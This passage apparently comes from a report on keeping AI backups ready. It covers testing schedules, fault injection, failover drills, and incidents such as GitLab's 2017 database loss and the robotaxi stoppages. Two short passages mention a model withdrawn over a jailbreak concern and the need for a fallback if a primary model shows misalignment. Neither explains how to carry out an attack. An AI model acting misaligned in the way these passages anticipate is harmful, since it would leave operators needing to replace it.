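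Before staff release work they postponed during the handover, they should check for time limits like the one that made GitHub drop 200,000 events. They should also release the work gradually, because releasing it all at once could overload the primary just after its return, which would look like the original fault coming back.

Finally, before returning work to the primary, the operator should decide what would trigger another switch to the backup. As with Neural Simplex's return rule, the conditions for switching to the backup and for returning to the primary should be far enough apart to prevent repeated switching. The backup should stay ready until the circumstances that caused the failure have recurred. If the primary failed under a Monday morning's load, the hospital should keep the backup ready through at least the next Monday morning.

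Customers could see no such condition for the return of Fable 5. The order of 12 June gave no specific details of the security concern, according to the company statement that Willison reproduced, so customers could not judge at the time what would end the withdrawal or what might later cause another. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The draft proposal set no score at which a model would have to go offline. Until someone sets such a score, a customer that returned to Fable 5 has good reason to keep its connection to another model working.

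## Testing readiness before it is needed

A backup that worked when the hospital approved it may not work a year later, even if nobody has touched it, because the systems and people around it keep changing. Regular tests find the resulting faults, and a simple formula gives a rough estimate of how often to run them.

### Why an idle backup decays

A backup can develop hidden faults. Its logins and access keys can expire. A provider can change the format of its replies so that the hospital's software can no longer read them. The list of departments in the backup's prompt can go out of date. The engineer who wrote the switching procedure may leave before anyone else has carried it out.

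*Maelstrom*, by Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, describes the system Facebook uses to move work out of a failing data centre. Before the company practised this regularly, it often responded slowly to disasters because its tools had not kept up with changes to its software and equipment.

Language models are also retired and replaced roughly every 12 months, according to Casey and colleagues. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five genuine migrations away from a retired model happened after the model had stopped answering. Late migrations were more common when the provider had given less notice. Users complain the same day a primary stops answering, but nobody would notice a retired backup until they tested it or needed it.

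### The standard estimate

Safety engineers have the same problem with equipment such as emergency shutdown valves, which do nothing until an accident. Suppose hidden faults arise at random at a constant rate λ, and a test at regular intervals of length *T* finds and repairs them all. At time *t* after a test, the chance that the backup has a fault is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. This chance rises in nearly a straight line from zero to λT, so its average is about half of λT:

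U ≈ λT/2

Here *U* is the average share of time for which the backup is out of order. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, get the exact value by averaging the curve instead of the straight line:

U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / λT

Suppose the hospital's backup develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.02 a month, or about one every four years, and the hospital needs the backup six times a year.

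| Test interval | λT | Approximate *U* | Exact *U* | Failed handovers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.02 | 1% | 1.0% | 0.06 |
| One year | 0.24 | 12% | 11.1% | 0.7 |

According to the formula, halving the test interval has the same benefit as halving the fault rate. Testing more often is usually easier, because many faults come from changes the hospital doesn't control.

The 1 per cent unavailability used earlier to estimate joint outages is therefore reasonable only if the hospital tests its backup about once a month. With yearly tests, the time with neither system working would rise from 4.8 hours a year to about 8.8.

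### Where the estimate goes wrong

The last column of the table treats the six calls as separate chances of failure, although one fault could make several fail in a row. In practice, the first failed handover would reveal the fault. If staff then repaired it immediately, there would be about 0.19 failed handovers a year with yearly tests and 0.05 with monthly ones. Monthly testing would still prevent nearly three-quarters of the failures, compared with the nine-tenths implied by the table. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, restricts the λT/2 formula to equipment that operators need at most once a year, and at most twice as often as they test it. The hospital exceeds the first limit however often it tests.

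Repairs also take time. If a repair lasts *R* on average, it adds about λR to the share of time the backup is unavailable. *Prompt Migration* reports that the company Tursio spent a couple of months on its first move to a new model, and that a structured method cut this to a couple of weeks. If each repair took the hospital two weeks, that would add 0.9 percentage points to the backup's unavailability, nearly doubling it for monthly tests. But during a repair, staff would know the backup was out of order and could put a nurse on standby.

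The assumed constant rate of 0.02 faults a month is doubtful for hosted models. If providers retire a model about every 12 months, retirement alone produces 0.083 faults a month, four times the assumed total. When the provider announces the retirement date, a calendar reminder handles this better than a random test, but a reminder can't cover undisclosed changes. Researchers measured 2.2 of these a year at Fireworks. At that rate, only one in nine would have to break something to produce 0.02 faults a month.

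The formula also assumes that a backup either works or doesn't. A language model's miss rate could gradually rise from 3 to 6 per cent, and a test that checked only whether the model answered would still pass it every time. Testing more often also doesn't reduce common-cause failures unless the tests find the shared dependency.

Finally, the hospital doesn't know λ. Even if 12 monthly tests in a row found no fault, λ could still be as high as 0.25 a month, by the same reasoning as the 3/*n* bound used in vetting. At that rate, the backup would be out of order about 12 per cent of the time, even with monthly tests.

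### Tests that miss some faults

Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, call a test perfect if it takes place under the same conditions as a real emergency, reveals every hidden fault, introduces no new ones, and is followed by repairs that leave the equipment as good as new. They consider these assumptions unrealistic, though sometimes close enough to be useful.

Test coverage, *c*, is the share of hidden faults that a test can reveal. The rest stay in place until something more thorough, such as a complete overhaul, finds them. If that happens at intervals of length *L*, then

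U ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

Suppose the hospital's monthly test can reveal 70 per cent of faults, and the rest stay hidden until staff rebuild the whole arrangement every 24 months. Faults the test can reveal put the backup out of order 0.7 per cent of the time and the hidden ones 7.2 per cent, a total of about 7.9 per cent, which is nearly eight times the figure the simple formula gives. Running the same test every week would reduce the total only to 7.4 per cent, while adding a thorough test every six months would reduce it to 2.5 per cent.

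Rausand and Lundteigen estimate coverage by listing the kinds of fault and working out what share of each a test can find. The invented figures below are for a monthly test in which the hospital's staff start the backup and send it a few messages.

| Kind of fault | Share of all hidden faults | Share of this kind the test finds |
|---|---|---|
| Expired logins and changed interfaces | 50% | All |
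| Outdated or altered models, prompts and data | 30% | Two-thirds |
| Forgotten procedures and missing staff | 20% | None |

The total is 50 + 20 + 0, or 70 per cent. An operator can check this estimate by planting faults, such as an expired key in the backup's settings, and seeing whether the routine test finds them. If the test found seven out of ten, the estimate would again be 70 per cent, but with so few faults the true coverage could be from about 35 to 93 per cent.

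### From reading the plan to switching at peak load

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading through the plan | Missing steps, names of people who have left | Whether any step works |
| Starting the backup | Expired logins, retired models | Whether the answers are good |
| Replaying old cases | Worse answers to familiar messages | Faults in the live connections |
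| Sending it a share of live work | Faults anywhere between the patient and the nurse | Problems with fencing or a full load |
| Full announced switch | Faults in fencing, transfer and return | How long unprepared staff take to respond |
| Full unannounced switch | Slow detection, confusion over who decides | Problems that appear only at busier times |
| Switch at peak load | Rate limits, growing queues, too few staff | Failures the drill doesn't imitate |

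A written plan can fail at its first step. Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes DiRT, Google's annual disaster drill, which began in 2006 according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Google had a written plan for emergency communications, but in the first drill only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line could hold no more than 40. Another drill simulated a long power cut at a data centre, which meant staff had to buy a large amount of diesel. They did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

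Giving the backup a small share of live work is the easiest way to find many faults early. If the hospital sent it 5 per cent of messages, or about five an hour, an expired login would usually show within 12 minutes. But this is only a partial test, like those engineers run on emergency valves. Closing a valve 15 per cent of the way shows that it isn't stuck, without stopping the plant, but doesn't show that it can close completely. Similarly, a backup that handles five messages an hour may still exceed its rate limit at 100.

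An announced switch doesn't test noticing the failure or deciding to switch, which take up 15 of the handover's 21 minutes, because the engineer is already at the keyboard. O'Reilly's *Real Breaking* describes a team that spent four or five hours dealing with simulated database failures. The organisers then told everyone that the exercise was over, but privately decided to test the fallbacks, which gave them a realistic test of people who weren't expecting a failure. A hospital should be more careful about surprising exhausted staff, because their mistakes could affect patients.

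A backup that passes a test at low load can fail at high load. Suppose the backup is a nurse who reads 120 messages an hour. She would easily pass a test on a Tuesday evening, when only 40 an hour arrive. If 200 an hour arrived on Monday morning, her queue would keep growing, and every urgent message that came in more than about 14 minutes after the failure would be late.

The hospital doesn't have to run a full switch, its most disruptive test, every month. Continuous live work could find access faults almost immediately, a monthly replay could find model and prompt faults, and a full switch every three months could find faults in procedures. If each test found every fault of its kind, the backup would be out of order about 0.9 per cent of the time.

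An operator with two backups should also stagger their tests. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, compares testing two identical standby components at the same time with testing them half a test interval apart. Staggering halves the peak chance that both are out of order and lowers the average chance by more than a third, as long as their faults are independent.

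### Injecting faults

A handover drill needs a failure to start it. Waiting for a real one would take too long, so engineers cause one at a chosen point and watch what follows, a method called fault injection. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) gives the main reasons for doing this with AI agents: many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in live use, and engineers can repeat an injected fault under the same conditions.

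Netflix popularised the practice, which became known as chaos engineering, in live services with a set of tools called the Simian Army. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies it to language-model agents, testing how they cope when tools time out, reject requests because of rate limits or change the format of their data. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents software that can delay messages between agents, or delay or alter a model's output. The software labels each fault in the trace of the agents' work, so engineers can follow its effects from one agent to the next.

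The length and pattern of a fault matter as much as its type. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects permanent, transient and intermittent faults based on incidents from 1,774 code repositories for MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools. All three would be useful in the hospital's tests. A permanent fault should cause a switch to the backup, but a fault lasting ten seconds should not, because the software can resend the request. An intermittent fault that affects 20 per cent of requests would show whether the system keeps switching between primary and backup, and would also check the 19-minute detection time estimated earlier.

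Injecting wrong answers is more dangerous, because changing "urgent" to "not urgent" in live replies would endanger patients. The hospital could instead send the original replies to the nurses' queue and altered copies to the monitor. This would test the alarm and the decision to switch without hiding any patient's message. The injected faults also need a label visible to the engineers running the drill, so that nobody mistakes a real failure for part of the exercise.

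### Regular drills in cloud services

Facebook tested its readiness for a failing data centre by draining one, which means moving its traffic elsewhere. The first attempts took more than ten hours and involved only web servers, and faults and unknown dependencies kept interrupting the work. By the time of the *Maelstrom* paper, the company could drain all user-facing traffic from any data centre in under 40 minutes. It ran several of these tests a week, at busy and quiet times, and a more severe test every quarter that cut a data centre off completely. Practice doesn't explain all of the improvement, because Facebook also built better software during those years, though the software improved partly because the tests kept finding faults.

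In one test, staff restored web traffic to a data centre before restoring another service that the traffic relied on. Errors rose in proportion to the traffic and continued for more than five hours, until staff restored the second service. They then added the dependency to the written procedure. Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that draining live traffic revealed such dependencies better than analysing logs did.

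Facebook used the same procedures in real disasters as in its drills. When cut fibres removed more than 85 per cent of one data centre's network capacity, staff moved most user-facing traffic away in about 17 minutes. Another time, a bad configuration change crashed the search software in one data centre. Staff detected the failure in two minutes and moved the traffic away in seven, which protected users before anyone found the cause, which took 20 minutes.

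AWS will automatically move customers' traffic away from a failing group of data centres only if they also accept practice runs, which take place about weekly, according to AWS's *How zonal autoshift and practice runs work*. Each run lasts 30 minutes. AWS advises customers to keep enough spare capacity running beforehand. For example, an application that needs 30 servers should have 15 in each of three locations, so that it still has 30 after losing one. A practice run uses real traffic to check whether the remaining capacity is enough. But it moves work between copies of the same application, so it tests the switch and wouldn't show whether a different model could do the job.

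The most severe drills imitate failures that give no warning. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how the company cut the power to entire regions, each a cluster of data centres, without preparing them. Engineers then deliberately waited as long as a response usually takes in a real incident before acting.

Meta worked up to this in stages, starting with regions not yet in service and "shadow" regions that copied live ones, then its newest and smallest live regions, and finally large ones. It found that the shutdown signals sent to services also stopped the software coordinating the shutdown. The hospital could make the same mistake if its switching software logged in with the primary's account, because fencing the primary would stop the handover halfway. Meta's drills mostly tested storage and databases, and it was still working towards testing regions with live customer traffic.

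### Running a drill safely

Meta first decided which effects it would accept. Brief errors were tolerable, but losing stored data, permanently damaging a building or causing lasting trouble in another region was not. The hospital could accept a few minutes' delay for ordinary messages but no delay for urgent ones. It could then plan its first full switch like this:

- **Limits:** the drill takes place on a quiet evening, covers one message queue and leaves the backup in control for no more than 30 minutes.
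- **Protection:** a nurse reads every message as it arrives, on a separate screen, and immediately passes on any urgent one.
- **Observer:** a senior nurse who has no other part in the drill keeps the times and can end it alone.
- **Abort condition:** the observer ends the drill if the reading nurse falls ten minutes behind, a message disappears or a real incident begins elsewhere.
- **Way back:** staff have already practised returning control to the primary with test messages.

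Returning control from the backup to the main system needs its own test. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a drill that became a real emergency and lasted longer than necessary because nobody had tested the procedure for undoing it. Google now requires that test before any drill of this size. The return can cause problems even when the switch to the backup went well. After one real network fault, Facebook's storage system tried to catch up at more than ten times its normal rate, which filled the network and delayed other services.

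Software can enforce some of these conditions. AWS's *Best practices when you configure zonal autoshift* requires at least one alarm that ends a practice run if the application starts performing poorly. Customers can add another that prevents a run from starting during an incident. At the hospital, an alarm could detect a sudden rise in errors, but a person would still have to watch for urgent messages that the backup had put in the wrong place.

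Google staffs a command centre during DiRT, where experts watch every test and can reverse it. Teams cannot skip a test by claiming that their service would pass, but they can skip one that everyone knows it would fail, and Google then counts the service as having failed.

### Measures and pass marks

The clock should start when the organisers inject the fault. If it started when the alarm sounded, the result would exclude the time the monitor took to detect the failure, even if that was 40 minutes.

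| Measure | How the hospital measures it | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | From the injected fault to the alarm | 5 minutes |
| Time to control | From the injected fault until a nurse's screen shows the first live message sorted by the backup | 21 minutes |
| Work lost or repeated | Comparing the record of incoming messages with the queue | None |
| Quality under the backup | Sending 300 urgent messages with known answers | At most 8 missed |
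| Return | Counting messages again after the primary resumes | None lost or repeated |

The known messages are needed because the drill itself contains too few urgent ones. If 40 messages an hour arrived that evening, the backup would receive about 20 in half an hour, and only one would be urgent. Sorting that one correctly would provide almost no information about the backup's miss rate.

The hospital should count the drill as a pass only if staff meet every mark by following the written procedure. If an engineer finished in 18 minutes by remembering an unwritten password, the drill failed, because that engineer might be away next time. An interrupted drill isn't a pass either. AWS records interrupted runs separately from successes, whatever the reason for stopping them.

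Several passes in a row are still limited evidence. Twelve clean drills would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 22 per cent of such handovers fail. Drills are more useful for finding faults than for proving a low failure rate, so someone has to fix those faults. After a failed test, Facebook ran another to check the repair.

### What should trigger another test

Testing the backup on a fixed schedule isn't enough, because a change can break it between tests. A new test should follow any change that cancels the backup's approval and any change to the software around the backup. A change to the primary can also matter if it alters the notes the backup will inherit or the format of incoming messages.

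The readiness test should suit what has changed. After renewing an access key, staff need only start the backup and send a message through it. After the engineers who know the procedure leave, their replacements should carry out a full switch. For a new model version, *Prompt Migration* recommends running a fixed set of tests and repairing the prompts that fail until every test passes. The operator then tries the model on the current workload, adds any new failures to the fixed set and repeats the process.

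A real handover is also a test, and the hospital should record the same measurements as in a drill. A successful handover can replace the next scheduled drill if it exercised the same steps. If the handover fails, the hospital should repair the fault and then run a drill to check that the repair worked. The analyst Johnny Yu tells ITPro that organisations should also check AI output after a recovery, because the same input doesn't always produce the same answer.

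### The risk of drilling and the risk of waiting

DiRT drills have caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. Golay warns that testing standby equipment can take it out of service or damage it, and that testers may restore it incorrectly or disconnect the wrong component. He considers human error usually the most important danger.

Too many tests can therefore make a backup less available. If each test puts it out of use for a time *s*, including any repair, Golay's formula gives the interval with the least downtime:

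T* = √(2s/λ)

If *s* is two hours and λ is 0.02 a month, the best interval between tests is about 16 days. The backup would then be unavailable about 1.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent with monthly tests and at least 11 per cent with yearly tests. Monthly testing is close enough to the best that the hospital would gain little from calculating the interval more precisely.

A test can also leave a new fault behind. Suppose staff forget to restore a setting after one test in 100, and nobody finds out until the next test. This adds about one percentage point to the backup's downtime however often they test, enough to double the simple estimate for monthly testing. A quick check after each drill that the backup still starts would remove much of this risk.

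The hospital can compare the accidents that full switches might cause with the failures they would prevent. On the more cautious figures, testing monthly instead of yearly would prevent about 0.14 failed handovers a year and require 11 more drills. If an accident in a drill did as much harm as a failed handover, monthly drills would be worthwhile only if each had less than a 1.3 per cent chance of causing one. With a nurse reading every message, an accident might do a tenth of the harm, and the limit would rise to 13 per cent. The first few drills are probably the most dangerous, so the hospital should hold them when few messages are arriving.

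In a drill, unlike a real outage, the primary still works, so if the backup fails, staff can return the messages to the primary within minutes and investigate afterwards. The head of nursing may still decide that an unannounced switch on a Monday morning would be too dangerous. If the reason is that the backup could not cope, the hospital should treat the backup as having failed the test and arrange for a second nurse to be available on Mondays.

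## How untested backups create false confidence

A backup plan affects people's decisions long before anything fails. If managers believe a backup will take over when the primary system stops, a failure seems less serious to them. They give the primary more of the work, spend less on making it reliable, and let older ways of doing the job lapse because the backup seems to make them unnecessary. These decisions are sensible if the backup works, but if it doesn't, the operator depends more on the primary than before and has no protection when it fails.

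### When a backup is worse than none

Suppose that before the hospital had any backup, it kept a few nurses in practice at sorting messages, and an outage typically made four urgent messages late. The hospital then signs a contract for a second model and moves the nurses to other work. If the second model fails during an outage, 20 urgent messages are now late. Let *L₀* be the harm from an outage before the operator had a backup, *L₁* the harm when the operator relies on a backup that fails, and *r* the chance that the backup works. If a working backup prevents all the harm, relying on it is worse than having none when

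r < 1 − L₀/L₁

For the hospital, the threshold is 80 per cent. A backup that works 70 per cent of the time would be worse than having none, because it would make six messages late in an average outage instead of four. At the earlier rate of 0.02 hidden faults a month, the chance that an untested backup works drops below 80 per cent after about 11 months. After four years the chance is about 38 per cent, and an average outage makes 12 urgent messages late.

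The harm in this example comes from the hospital letting its nurses fall out of practice. If it had kept them in practice, even a poor backup would have helped a little.

Incident reports document parts of this mechanism, including backups that had stopped working without anyone noticing. In GitLab's 2017 incident, the company had left a safeguard switched off partly because it trusted its other backups. The wider claim that operators in general become more dependent because they have a backup on paper is an inference. Testing it would require comparing similar operators with and without such plans.

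Research on drivers gives mixed support to the idea that people become careless when they feel protected. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars drove more dangerously, which cancelled out the benefit. Cohen and Einav (2003) found little sign of this when American states made seat belts compulsory. But a seat belt nearly always works, so a driver who becomes slightly careless may still be safer overall. An operator who becomes careless because of an untested backup can't count on being safer, because the backup may not work.

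### Amazon's case against fallback

A backup can also do harm directly. Around 2001, Amazon's retail website began showing how quickly each product could ship. The supply-chain database that held this information could not keep up with the website's requests, because some pages listed 25 or more products. Engineers gave each web server a cache, a separate program that stored recent answers. If the cache failed, the server would query the database directly.

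This fallback worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, and every web server queried the database instead. The database locked up, and the web servers could not load any pages because they were all waiting for it. Amazon's warehouses worldwide also stopped work because they relied on the same database. Without the fallback, the pages would still have loaded, but without shipping times.

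Testing the fallback by stopping one cache could have missed the problem. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 web servers each had its own cache, and the caches answered 95 per cent of requests, leaving 5 per cent for the database. If one cache failed, the database's load would rise by 19 per cent, which it could probably handle, and engineers would conclude that the fallback worked. If all 100 failed, the load would be 20 times normal.

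Jacob Gabrielson, an engineer at the company, tells this story in the AWS article on avoiding fallback. He argues that engineers can rarely reproduce the conditions in which a fallback will run. For example, they can make a program's request for memory fail in a test, but in real use such a request usually fails because the whole machine is short of memory, which would affect the fallback too. A fallback may also add work to a system already under strain. Writing one error message to a log is harmless, but if every request suddenly produces an error, writing the messages can slow the machine or crash it.

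He also asks why engineers don't use the fallback all the time if it is more reliable than the primary. If it is worse in some way, they need a reason to accept that in an emergency. Amazon's team had no good answer in 2001. They had added the caches because the database could not handle direct queries, and then planned to send it direct queries whenever the caches failed.

Gabrielson recommends several alternatives:

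- **A more reliable primary.** A team could choose a more dependable database instead of writing code to switch between two.
- **Returning the error.** The program that made the request can try again later.
- **Sending data in advance.** AWS delivers access credentials to its customers' servers before they need them, and the credentials stay valid for many hours, so a short fault in delivery has no effect.
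- **Constant use of both paths.** As described earlier, this turns the fallback into failover.
- **Control of retries.** Retries can overload a system in the same way as a fallback, so Amazon's engineers set alarms for when they become frequent. A system can also send duplicate requests routinely, so that its load doesn't jump when something fails.

The article describes only one outage in detail, so it is better evidence of how much harm a fallback can do than of how often fallbacks cause harm. Gabrielson reports that Amazon's engineers have usually gained more from improving the primary system than from adding a rarely used fallback, but he gives no figures.

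### How far the argument applies to AI

Gabrielson asks why nobody uses the fallback all the time. If the fallback is a weaker model kept in case the primary proves untrustworthy, a reasonable answer is that the primary does better work on ordinary days.

A developer that claims it would stop using a powerful model at the first serious sign of misalignment has to show what would do the work instead, so the safety case for that model may depend on a weaker one. Making the primary model more reliable would not replace the backup, because a misaligned model can be available 100 per cent of the time. Retrying a request would send it to the same suspect model. Neither would have helped customers when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

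The warning about sudden load applies fully to AI, because a failed provider's customers tend to move to the same few competitors at the same time. This is one suggested explanation for ChatGPT's part in the outages of 3 September 2026.

After a Claude outage on 2 June 2026, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) warned that switching automatically between different models makes a system more complex, and that each model needs its own tests. A simpler option is to use the same model through a second host. The hospital could then keep its prompt and would be protected if the first host failed, but not if the model itself were faulty or its maker had withdrawn it.

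Gabrielson accepts that some systems need a fallback, and recommends using it in production as often as possible. If the backup is a weaker model, this leads to more errors. Suppose the hospital let its backup sort 5 per cent of messages alone, including six urgent ones a day, and the backup missed 5 per cent of urgent messages compared with the primary's 2 per cent. The hospital would miss about one more urgent message every five or six days than it does now.

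The hospital could avoid this by having both models sort those messages and treating a message as urgent if either model marked it urgent. Nurses would read a few more false alarms, but they would still see every urgent message the primary caught. The backup would still get the regular use that exposes faults early. If the hospital later stopped trusting the primary, it could use the backup's answers alone.

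### GitLab's four backup methods

GitLab hosts software projects, along with users' comments and accounts. On 31 January 2017, its engineers were trying to repair the standby copy of its main database, which had fallen behind under heavy load. One engineer meant to delete the standby's files so that copying could start again, but ran the command on the main database instead. The engineer noticed within a second or two, but the command had already deleted about 300 gigabytes. The engineers couldn't recover the data from the standby because they had already deleted its data too.

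GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) lists four procedures that might have restored the data.

| Method | Its purpose | What it was worth that night |
|---|---|---|
| Standby database | Taking over from the main database | Nothing, because engineers had emptied it for the repair |
| Daily export to Amazon storage | Recovering lost data | Nothing, because the storage was empty |
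| Daily disk snapshots in Microsoft's Azure cloud | Restoring a whole disk | Nothing, because GitLab had not turned them on for the database servers |
| Daily snapshots for the test environment | Giving engineers realistic data for tests | One copy almost 24 hours old, and an extra one about six hours old |

The only method that worked was one GitLab had not intended for disaster recovery. A six-hour-old copy existed only because an engineer had happened to make one that afternoon for an unrelated test. GitLab restored from it and lost about six hours of changes, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. Without that copy, it would have lost almost a full day's changes. Copying the data back took around 18 hours because the test environment used slow, cheap disks.

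GitLab's daily export had failed because it ran on a server that held no database, so the software could not determine which version of the export tool to use and chose one that was too old. The tool stopped with an error each time, and the system sent an email about each error. The receiving mail server rejected these emails because they lacked the required authentication, which GitLab had not noticed.

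The Azure snapshots are the clearest evidence that one backup can weaken another. GitLab says it had not turned them on for its database servers because it assumed its other procedures were sufficient. Another reason was that restoring a snapshot could take days. Misplaced confidence was therefore only part of the reason GitLab went without a safeguard that might have worked.

The number of backup methods GitLab had would have misled an outsider about how well its data was protected. Neither the export nor the Azure snapshots could have restored the database, even before the repair began. Trying once to restore from the export would have revealed the empty storage, but GitLab found that nobody had been responsible for testing it. Its planned improvements included hourly snapshots, automatic restore tests, and a named owner responsible for keeping the data safe.

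### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo's driverless taxis had a backup that worked every day but could not cope with hundreds of cars needing it at once. When a car's software can't determine what to do, it can send a question to remote staff. The staff answer, and the car continues to drive itself.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A car that asked for confirmation waited at the intersection until someone answered.

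According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's transport regulator, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and staff fell behind. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 p.m. Nine minutes earlier, the mayor had texted its chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

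Demand rose so sharply because the cars all had the same problem. On a normal day, one car might be stuck behind a delivery van while another is unable to get through roadworks, and these problems are unrelated. Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. It has declined to disclose how many remote staff it has for each car, so the figures that follow are invented. Suppose each car normally needs an agent 1 per cent of the time. On average about eight would need help at once, and 17 agents would be enough more than 99 per cent of the time. If a power cut raised each car's need to 5 per cent, about 41 would need help at once.

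Stanford CIS, a centre that studies technology law, points out that some of the waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to release them in a particular order. That is hard if the system treats each car's request separately.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, and in over 96 per cent of them the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of these stops were due to ordinary traffic rather than dark signals. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve a car in at least 63 cases. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably counted stops as cars. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

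The same event strained Waymo's other safeguards. The company told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency services. The power cut had also reached some of its own buildings, so it had started calling cars back at about 3 p.m.

Unlike GitLab's export, this backup had worked before, during smaller power cuts, but Waymo had written its rules for confirmation requests when it had fewer cars. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

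Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as without power so that cars there request confirmation less often. At the hearing, it also described better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most important problems first. Most of these changes reduce the demand on remote staff or help Waymo react sooner. They are sensible and in line with Gabrielson's advice to improve the primary, but the alert and the marked areas would help much less if something other than a power outage caused every car to request help at once. Waymo would not tell the hearing when it would increase its capacity to respond.

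In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules to ensure backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the California regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's current rulemaking to address.

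### More robotaxi stoppages in 2026

On 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports no injuries, although some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car in the middle of a ring road. The car had an emergency line for this kind of breakdown, but he said in City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* that he could not get through, and his video showed the system repeatedly hanging up on his calls.

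The Chinese authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi permits and asked local governments to review safety, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. They resumed issuing permits after the review ended in late June. As of late July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause of the outage, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not judge whether the same failure could happen again.

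During holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July, some Waymo cars ran out of charge while waiting and blocked traffic for hours, according to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026). Stopping is a safe state only if the car can remain in it, and a car with a flat battery can't move even when staff tell it to. On 18 November, Waymo paused its service in the city after cars stopped on flooded streets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

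Two days later the company recalled its robotaxis for a software update. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, attributes the recall to problems with closed motorway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic. The second problem matters for power cuts because police had to direct traffic at some intersections during the December 2025 power cut. A full rehearsal of a long power cut, with officers directing traffic, might have revealed this problem months earlier.

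### When the backup is a person

Many plans name a person as the last backup. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this arrangement is weak. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who also has to take over when the automation fails. But an operator who only watches gradually loses the skill to do the work. Failures also tend to happen when the plant is behaving strangely, so taking over requires more skill than usual.

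Bainbridge pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned to run it by hand, but their successors would not have. If a fifth of the hospital's nurses left each year and their replacements never sorted messages without the model, after three years only about half the staff would ever have done so, and after five years about a third, even though the plan would still name "a nurse" as the backup.

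She also argued that the most reliable systems may require the most training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or having them practise in a simulator. A simulator can't fully prepare them for faults that nobody has foreseen.

Some parts of a skill fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) describes a simulator test of 16 airline pilots. Their ability to fly by hand had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising failed instruments. By analogy, a nurse at the hospital might still read messages quickly but be slower to recognise which vague ones are urgent.

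A study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, suggests that some skill may fade within months. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. It compares examinations that doctors still did without AI in the three months after its introduction with examinations from the three months before.

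Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without AI (22.4 per cent). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, also below the original rate. One might expect the AI to make up for lost skill if nothing else had changed, so this result suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed too. Researchers at other hospitals would need to repeat the study, ideally assigning some doctors at random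 to work without AI throughout.

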